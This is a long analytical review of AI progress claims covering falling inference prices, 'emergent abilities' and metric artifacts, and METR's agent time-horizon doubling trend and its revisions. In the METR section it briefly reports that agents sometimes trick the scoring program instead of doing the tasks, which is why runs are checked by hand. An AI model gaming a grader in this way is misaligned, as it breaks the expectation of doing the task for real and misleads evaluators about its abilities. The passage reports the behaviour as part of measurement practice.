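The latest large study, *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), supports Altman's number fairly well. It tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, including reasoning models and counting the full cost of an answer. Since 2023 this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) adds that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing.

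As with Altman, the example that spread showed a faster fall in price than the overall trend. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) highlights the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, which fell from about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026. That is about a 725-fold drop in under 18 months, or at least 80-fold a year.

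CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from August 2026, estimates that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth as much as a year earlier. The estimate uses the cost per task published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline, using a price index based on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. The price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for quality, the price per token fell by a factor of 2.1 a year (0.73 on the natural-log scale). The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than the price per token fell.

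Much of the gap between 2 and 13 probably comes from which models are counted. Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index covers prices across the whole market, including many older, more expensive models still on sale. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months will see prices fall at close to Emberson and Roodman's rate, while one who keeps using the same model will see almost no decline. Zhu's index is also sensitive to how it measures quality. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly affected the ranking of the models but changed the yearly decline by 0.49, two-thirds of its size.

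### The price of the best model

Altman's claim is about the price of a given level of AI, and the best model's price can stay high while that price falls. In late 2024 Appenzeller noted that o1, then OpenAI's leading model, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. Du (2026) finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, with essentially no trend for flagships. Reasoning models in Du's data cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models.

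The best models have become more expensive to run on a benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. They had only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other tests, so the evidence that the cost rose is much stronger than the evidence for how fast it rose.

Artificial Analysis (2026) now publishes a cost per task that allows direct comparison, calculated by dividing the total cost of running its Intelligence Index by the number of tasks in it. The newsletter issue *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives summer 2026 costs of $2.75 per task for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $2.03 for Claude Opus 5. On a separate set of business tasks, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* gives $3.48 for Fable 5 and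 $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Fable 5 led by 12 points and cost over 100 times as much. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in that comparison, cost between $0.26 and $0.58.

The cost of using the best model doesn't rise with every release. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more performance* reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as its predecessor. But Opus 5 then scored a point higher than Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index and cost about a quarter less per task. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon slightly outscored the earlier Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less.

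These costs don't yet form a usable series for the best models. Artificial Analysis has moved from version 4.1 of its index in June 2026 to version 5.0.1, and changing the tasks changes the average cost per task even if the models and their prices stay the same. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* also lists two models at $0.00 per task. Gundlach and colleagues dropped such entries as likely promotional offers, and any analysis that fits a line to the logarithm of price must exclude them because zero has no logarithm.

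## The claim that abilities appear suddenly as models grow

On some tests, small language models do no better than guessing, but a larger model of the same kind does well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

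Sudden jumps in ability have been measured, but across models of different sizes rather than over time, so they don't give a yearly rate of progress. Strict scoring created or exaggerated many of them. On some tasks, though, models score at chance until they are good enough, even under smoother scoring. The claim that nobody can predict the jumps was reasonable in 2022, but the case for it has weakened since.

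### The jumps in the 2022 survey

The charts in Wei and colleagues' survey plot each model's test score against its training compute. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model answers a new question without further training. On short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, and Google's LaMDA models stayed there until about 10^23 FLOP.

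Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large crowd-sourced benchmark, by hand. They judged that 67 tasks were emergent and 58 improved smoothly, and they found 45 on which no model beat guessing. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, in some cases because they had too few questions. "Near random" has no exact cutoff, so the labels are partly a matter of judgment.

One test in the survey shows how easily researchers could misread scores that stay flat as models grow. In Word in Context, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had suggested, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

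The charts can't show how sudden the jumps are, because most model families come in only a few sizes. The survey includes no model from DeepMind's Gopher family between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the larger model used 43 times as much training compute. The smaller model scored about 25% on MMLU, which is chance on four-option questions, and the larger one did far better. The score might have jumped somewhere between those sizes or climbed gradually.

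### From a chart of scale to a forecast of surprises

Wei and colleagues described tasks that every model still failed as prime candidates for future emergence, and warned that risks could emerge too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's research center CSET, explains how people began to use "emergence" for abilities that arrive suddenly and unpredictably as models scale. According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), tech leaders had been promoting the idea for years. People in AI safety worried that a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

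Even a steep rise on the chart could look fairly gradual to someone following a developer's releases, because the axis shows training compute rather than time. If the developer's training compute grows fivefold each year, it takes 2.3 years to cover the gap between the two Gopher models.

The threshold also differs between model families. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks that larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had failed, and it used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and some design changes as possible reasons. Their chart alone can't predict when an ability will appear, because it doesn't show how fast compute grows or how fast better methods lower the threshold.

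### How exact-match scoring turns a steady gain into a leap

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 20 tokens long and the model gets a point only if all 20 are right. This is exact-match scoring. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

exact-match rate = p^20

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
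| 0.70 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Going from 0.70 to 0.80 removes two errors per answer but hardly changes the score. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes slightly fewer errors but raises the score by 70 percentage points. Someone who saw only the scores in the last column would think the ability had suddenly appeared.

A small test makes the early part look even flatter. With only 100 questions, a model at 0.70 would score exactly zero about 92% of the time, and a model at 0.80 about 31% of the time, even though neither model's true rate is zero.

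*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) bases its objection on the assumption that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of a correct token is e^(−loss), so for an answer of L tokens the exact-match rate is e^(−L × loss). A smooth fall in loss then produces a steep rise in the score, especially for longer answers. The paper acknowledges that errors on neighboring tokens aren't independent, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

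### Scoring the same answers differently

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that the emergent abilities Wei had labelled appeared under only four of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench. More than 92% of the cases appeared under two of those four, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives a point only if the model puts the highest probability on the right option. The rescoring experiments are better evidence, because that share would mean less if most tasks used those two metrics anyway.

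"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, the models' ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer was four or five digits long. The improvement looked smooth when the same answers were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact match. Four models are very few for judging the shape of a curve, but the extra questions do show that accuracies that had looked like zero were above zero.

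"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analyzed LaMDA's outputs published by BIG-Bench, because the model itself wasn't available to query. The jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the paper switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo created apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by changing only how the models were scored. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed able to reconstruct images. They got similar jumps in networks that recognize handwritten characters or digits by giving credit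 only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also raises a problem of selection. It counts at least 220 tasks and about 40 metrics in BIG-Bench, and about 10 model families. Multiplying these gives about 88,000 combinations, though the paper's own figure is about a million. A few of them would probably show a jump by chance.

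### Whether smoother scoring settles the matter

A user often needs the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is usually useless, and token edit distance treats an error in the first digit the same as one in the last. If a program works 1% of the time with one model and 82% with the next, the change matters to anyone who relies on it, even if each token improved only a little. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric depends on what people want. They also say that large models may have emergent abilities, and that their results cover only some of the claimed cases.

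Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They found that LaMDA's loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved with scale even while its scores stayed near chance. But they thought strict scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks and under metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for words and phrases shared with a reference answer. Both points are weaker than they seem, because a multiple-choice score is also all-or-nothing, and simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show that BLEU and one version of ROUGE can rise steeply when the error rate falls slightly.

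The best evidence that some thresholds are real comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, tested them repeatedly during training, and plotted their scores against loss rather than model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

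For the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but it was no better than a guesser's. Someone who gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and a model that is confidently wrong gets a worse score, up to 2. A model can therefore improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. This may weaken the LaMDA result, since Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities. It doesn't affect the arithmetic experiments.

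Du and colleagues found that improvement began suddenly once the loss fell below 2.2, but scores then climbed gradually as the loss fell further. That threshold applies only to their own data and tokenizer, so other developers can't use it as a warning sign.

### Jumps that depend on the training run

Most scaling charts show one training run per model size, but the result of a single run can depend heavily on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier findings that models of the same size may solve a task reliably or fail it completely, depending on their random starting parameters. Larger models succeed more often.

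Suppose a successful training run produces a model that scores 80% and a failed one produces a model that scores zero, and that 10%, 50% and 90% of runs succeed at three increasingly large model sizes. The average score would rise steadily, from 8% to 40% to 72%. A developer who trained one model of each size would see only zeros and 80s, and the size at which the score jumped would depend partly on luck.

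The study's own experiments used models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten runs at each size. Abilities appeared abruptly during training when a model learned certain attention patterns, which control how much it uses each earlier token. These abrupt gains came from a real change inside the model, not from the scoring method. However, the models were far smaller than GPT-3.

### Predicting scores in advance

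A smooth curve can still be hard to predict. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) points out that researchers didn't know how to predict where a jump would occur. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and different co-authors found that smoother metrics don't solve this problem. They tracked how closely scores on individual multiple-choice questions followed training compute.

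On ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the score compared the right answer's probability with those of the other options, and switching to the Brier score didn't help. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 6% to 10% but raises that of a wrong one from 3% to 12%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it has become more likely to produce the right answer. Forecasting whether a model will answer correctly therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers.

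*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. Only some of the other 28 showed sudden jumps, while the rest had scores that were noisy, showed no trend or got worse with scale. The pattern could also change with the setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, improved predictably in one study but rose and fell in another.

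Forecasts have since improved, mainly because researchers have found ways to get information from models that fail the test. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's worked solution. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the steps. Forecasts based on these measurements had about half the error of existing methods when extended to 18 times as much compute.

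van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier by degrees. They reveal part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token, and fit one curve to all the results:

accuracy = σ(β₁ × log₁₀(compute) + β₂ × hint + β₃)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the full version also has adjustable upper and lower limits. Setting the hint to zero gives the forecast for the original test. On GSM8K, models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP scored close to zero without hints. The method used their scores with hints to predict the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute, and came within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

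These forecasts were for models that already existed, and the model in the GSM8K example used only about a five-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. The method also needs worked solutions, which will be harder to get for problems at the frontier. Luck in training also affected the forecasts. With only one run at most sizes, the average error for the version with a stronger model rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

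Another difficulty is that post-training can give a model abilities that hardly show beforehand. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) notes that models score near zero on SWE-bench Verified before post-training because they can't yet operate the tools. Across ten models, the correlation between earlier scores on simpler coding tests and the later SWE-bench score ranged from 0.83 to −0.39, depending on the test. These correlations are rough because they come from only ten models, but a poorly chosen test could still mislead a developer.

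### Which jumps are artifacts

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* remains influential. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls emergent abilities one of the most interesting phenomena in scaling, then presents the objection that they may be a mirage. For arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers, the objection probably explains most of the steep rise in scores. It doesn't explain why models score at chance on MMLU until their loss is low enough.

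*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, also concludes that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs. At least one such change may be predictable: the appearance of induction heads, which are parts of a model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports advance forecasts of when they appear in individual runs. Nobody has shown that such forecasts work for something as broad as mathematical reasoning.

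A new report of a sudden ability therefore needs more evidence than a steep chart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether the jump still appears with a continuous score, with different prompts and when results are broken down by difficulty. It also recommends looking for changes inside the model that come before the jump. Testing more model sizes, with several training runs at each, would also help, but few developers can afford that at the scale where surprises would matter most.

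## The claim that agent task length doubles every few months

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps on its own. METR, a research nonprofit, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, defined as the time a human expert needs to do them. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Many people now quote a doubling time of four months or less.

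The claim is based on a dated series of measurements with public data, and no serious reanalysis so far has overturned the finding of fast exponential growth on METR's tasks. METR's central estimates of the doubling time in recent years range from about three to five and a half months. The task length estimated for any single model is much less certain. An error of a factor of two in either direction is normal, and the range has been wider for the best models of 2026. It also isn't clear whether the growth is exactly exponential. The tasks are tidier than most paid work, so an agent that finishes a day-long test task can't necessarily take over a day of somebody's job.

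### How METR arrives at a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. The idea resembles the older item response theory from educational testing, which estimates how hard each exam question is and how able each student is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead measures difficulty by how long people take to complete a task. That only makes sense if agents tend to fail at the tasks that take people longest. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) supports this, at least on this kind of task, describing human time as strongly predictive of whether a model succeeds. METR explains that agents struggle to string many actions together more than they lack the skill for any one of them.

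For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that checks whether the result is correct.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that nobody produced a usable time for 29% of the tasks, and that METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

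Each agent then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR's staff review suspicious runs by hand, since agents sometimes trick the scoring program instead of doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve for each agent:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the two numbers that the fit has to find. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate q follows from the same two numbers:

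horizon at rate q = h × (1 ÷ q − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

For a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is

120 minutes × (1 ÷ 4)^(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 120 × 0.099 ≈ 12 minutes

On this curve, a "two-hour" agent is predicted to complete about 95% of tasks that take a person one minute, 80% of those that take 12 minutes, and about 30% of those that take eight hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the time an agent can keep working unattended, though people often read it that way. METR first put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent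 has a 50% chance of success on each task of that length.

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting frontier models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons. The estimated horizons could have risen slowly, stayed flat or fallen over time, so the exponential growth comes from the data.

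METR's choice of models is less systematic than the rest of its method. It publishes a horizon for any public model once it has an estimate it trusts, but one evaluation takes at least a week or two, and METR doesn't try to test every model. The trend line can therefore omit a model that would have set a record. In the summer of 2026, METR's page still listed no result for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

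### The revisions from 2025 to 2026

The first version of the series, in March 2025, used 170 tasks. METR kept adding models to it during 2025, then replaced it in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1. The new version added 73 tasks, dropped 15, and changed the definition or human completion time of 53. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Version | Models since | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
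|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as first published | 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Original, with models up to late 2025 | 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, with old estimates before 2023 | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |

The main change between the second row and the third was to the tasks, and the models themselves stayed the same. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and those of older models tended to fall while those of newer models rose. The horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, Claude Opus 4's by 18%, o3's by 29%, and GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

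Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the faster rate comes mostly from a lower estimate for GPT-4. In the original data, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 172 days. In the new data, it rose from 3.5 minutes to 320, doubling every 151 days. Changing only GPT-4's figure would have given a doubling time of 155 days. The two-minute revision to GPT-4 affects the slope more than the half-hour revision to Opus 4.5 because it is the larger change on a logarithmic scale.

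METR does not fully accept that the difference between the two rates since 2023 is noise, even though their intervals overlap. The intervals allow for drawing a completely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks were carried over, so one would expect the two estimates to be closer than the intervals suggest. METR attributes the difference to the added tasks, which it says came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had updated the set without a rigid rule for what to include. The models are scored by a stated rule, but nobody has defined the population of tasks that the 228 are supposed to represent, which is probably the weakest point in the whole series.

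People can also correctly quote very different growth rates from the same January release, depending on the starting year they choose. The new data give a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, or growth of about 17 times a year, compared with 6.9 times a year for models since 2023. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* announced growth of 10 times a year, which is between the two.

In March 2026 METR fixed an error in the curve fitting. Its software had been adding a penalty on steep slopes, a common technique called regularization, which made every curve a little too shallow. To see why a shallow curve inflates the horizon of a strong model, suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and the curve has to go through that point. Then

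50% horizon = 1 hour × 4^(1 ÷ β)

For the same success rate on one-hour tasks, a model's 50% horizon is about 10 hours with a slope of 0.6 and about 7.2 hours with a slope of 0.7. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

By then the harder problem was saturation. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs much longer tasks that the model mostly fails, and it was running out of them. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it put a notice on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for just five of them, so the other lengths were guesses.

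The replacement, METR's next set of results, came out on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original set. Models did markedly worse on the open-ended tasks, which call for judgment.

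Growth continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. The report also says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The doubling time of 3.6 months might be a speed-up from January's 131 days (4.3 months), but the tasks changed again, and the previous change of tasks alone moved the estimate by 34 days. Both news reports also wrongly say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which was the January 2026 figure. The original figure was seven months, and a reader who doesn't know this will think that the doubling time has hardly changed since 2025.

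### How far one model's horizon can move

Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, wrote in January 2026 that people overstate the precision of METR's task-length estimates. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also saw little sense in caring whether a new model beat the previous record by 10% or 20%.

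Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is a good test case because its abilities were close to the limit of what the available tasks could measure. METR tested how its own modelling choices affected the model's estimate by making a series of changes, each of which another careful analyst might have chosen from the start.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (the standard method after the March fix) | 11 h 59 min |
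| One slope shared by all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Only the tasks that aren't public | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only private tasks, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The type of curve matters because the standard one predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail even trivial ones. Fitting those few failures makes the whole curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Since the 50% horizon can fall when a model improves, it is not a precise measurement.

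METR tried about ten other curves, including some with no fixed shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable curves gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and a factor of two for the 80% horizon. The choice of curve mattered less for most other models. The version with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on unseen tasks.

Leaving out the public tasks is a check for contamination, since a developer could have trained on them, deliberately or not. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, in either direction, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research problems. On three of them, the success rate rose to 100% with Opus 4.6, from 0%, 25% and 50% with Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks,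 and METR found no sign of memorization in some simple checks. Opus 4.6 also seems unusually good at this type of optimization problem in general. METR therefore regards the scores as legitimate, which seems right, but it means that a handful of tasks accounts for almost five hours of the model's horizon.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. In any noisy list, the largest values are likely to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than their labels. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the data, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36% under the standard method, but METR puts little weight on the exact number and couldn't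 rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A cruder check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, reduced recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

Eight attempts at one task provide far less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, because an agent's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the attempts were independent, all of them would have the same result in about 60% of cases. The actual share is 83%.

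Some corrections raise the estimates. METR ignores failed human attempts because, it says, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Using the ordinary average of the human times instead of the geometric mean would also increase the estimated task lengths by about 25%.

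The published interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, so even the lowest figure in the table is just inside it. The tasks the model solved are more direct evidence of its ability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, so whatever its exact horizon, it could do some work that takes an engineer more than a working day.

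### Why the doubling time is steadier than the horizons

Suppose METR's contractors were all twice as slow as they should have been. Every task would have a label twice as long as its true length, and every horizon would be twice too high. On a logarithmic scale

ln(2 × horizon) = ln 2 + ln(horizon)

so every point on the chart moves up by the same distance, and the line through them keeps its slope. The doubling time comes out exactly the same.

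METR treats the human time for each task as a known quantity. A reanalysis that ErnestScribbler published on 29 November 2026 used the actual data but treated the human times as uncertain, allowing for failed attempts, tasks with only a few attempts and tasks that no human completed, and carried that uncertainty through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A commenter on the forum post *how to game the metr plot* also reported that many different success curves still produce exponential growth.

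Errors that grow with task length would distort the trend more. If the short tasks had correct labels but the five-hour ones were really half as long, Opus 4.5's horizon would fall from 320 minutes to 160 while GPT-4's stayed at 3.5, and the doubling time between the two models would rise from 151 days to 179. Growth would be noticeably slower but still fast. Kwa argues that an error of this kind couldn't change the long-run doubling time much, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that it could still distort the apparent speed-up in 2025, since most of the long tasks have no measured times.

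METR may also have given its harder tasks to its stronger contractors, who would have finished them sooner than the average contractor. This would make the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. The bias remains untested, but ErnestScribbler thinks it could change the doubling time and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

A subtler problem is that METR's curve assumes each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In an October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this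 set is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one.

A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both gains are tenfold on METR's chart. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had one of about an hour. Between these two models, the frontier crossed the flat stretch, where longer tasks are not much harder, so part of the rise took less improvement than it appears to on the chart.

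The new method also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the comparison method on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the improvement came from six models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth. Their model gives each AI an ability score that isn't in minutes, hours or any other unit. After they stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's scale, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and much better than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good chart of general ability on these tasks, with labels in minutes and hours that are slightly wrong in places. These errors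 hardly affect the claim that agents are improving quickly, but they matter a good deal when using the chart to predict when agents will manage a task of a particular length.

### Whether the curve is really exponential

In its original study, METR fitted three curves to the data up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line on an ordinary scale or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-curve, which levels off, because the data show no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

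This rules out some extreme possibilities, but not the ones people mostly argue about. Nguyen and Fithian cite a February 2026 analysis in which Jonas Moss concludes that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories.

To see why this is so difficult, imagine one trend that doubles every 131 days and another whose first doubling takes 131 days but whose later doublings each take 10% less time than the one before.

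| Number of doublings | Days needed, constant rate | Days needed, each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 262 | 249 |
| 5 | 655 | 536 |
| 10 | 1,310 | 853 |
| No limit | Never finishes | 1,310 |

After two doublings, the trends are 13 days apart and their horizons differ by less than 10%, too little to detect when the error bars are a factor of two. By day 1,310, the first trend has grown by a factor of 1,024 and the second has gone to infinity. Most of the data that would distinguish them doesn't exist yet, and it would have to come from long tasks, which are the hardest to build and time.

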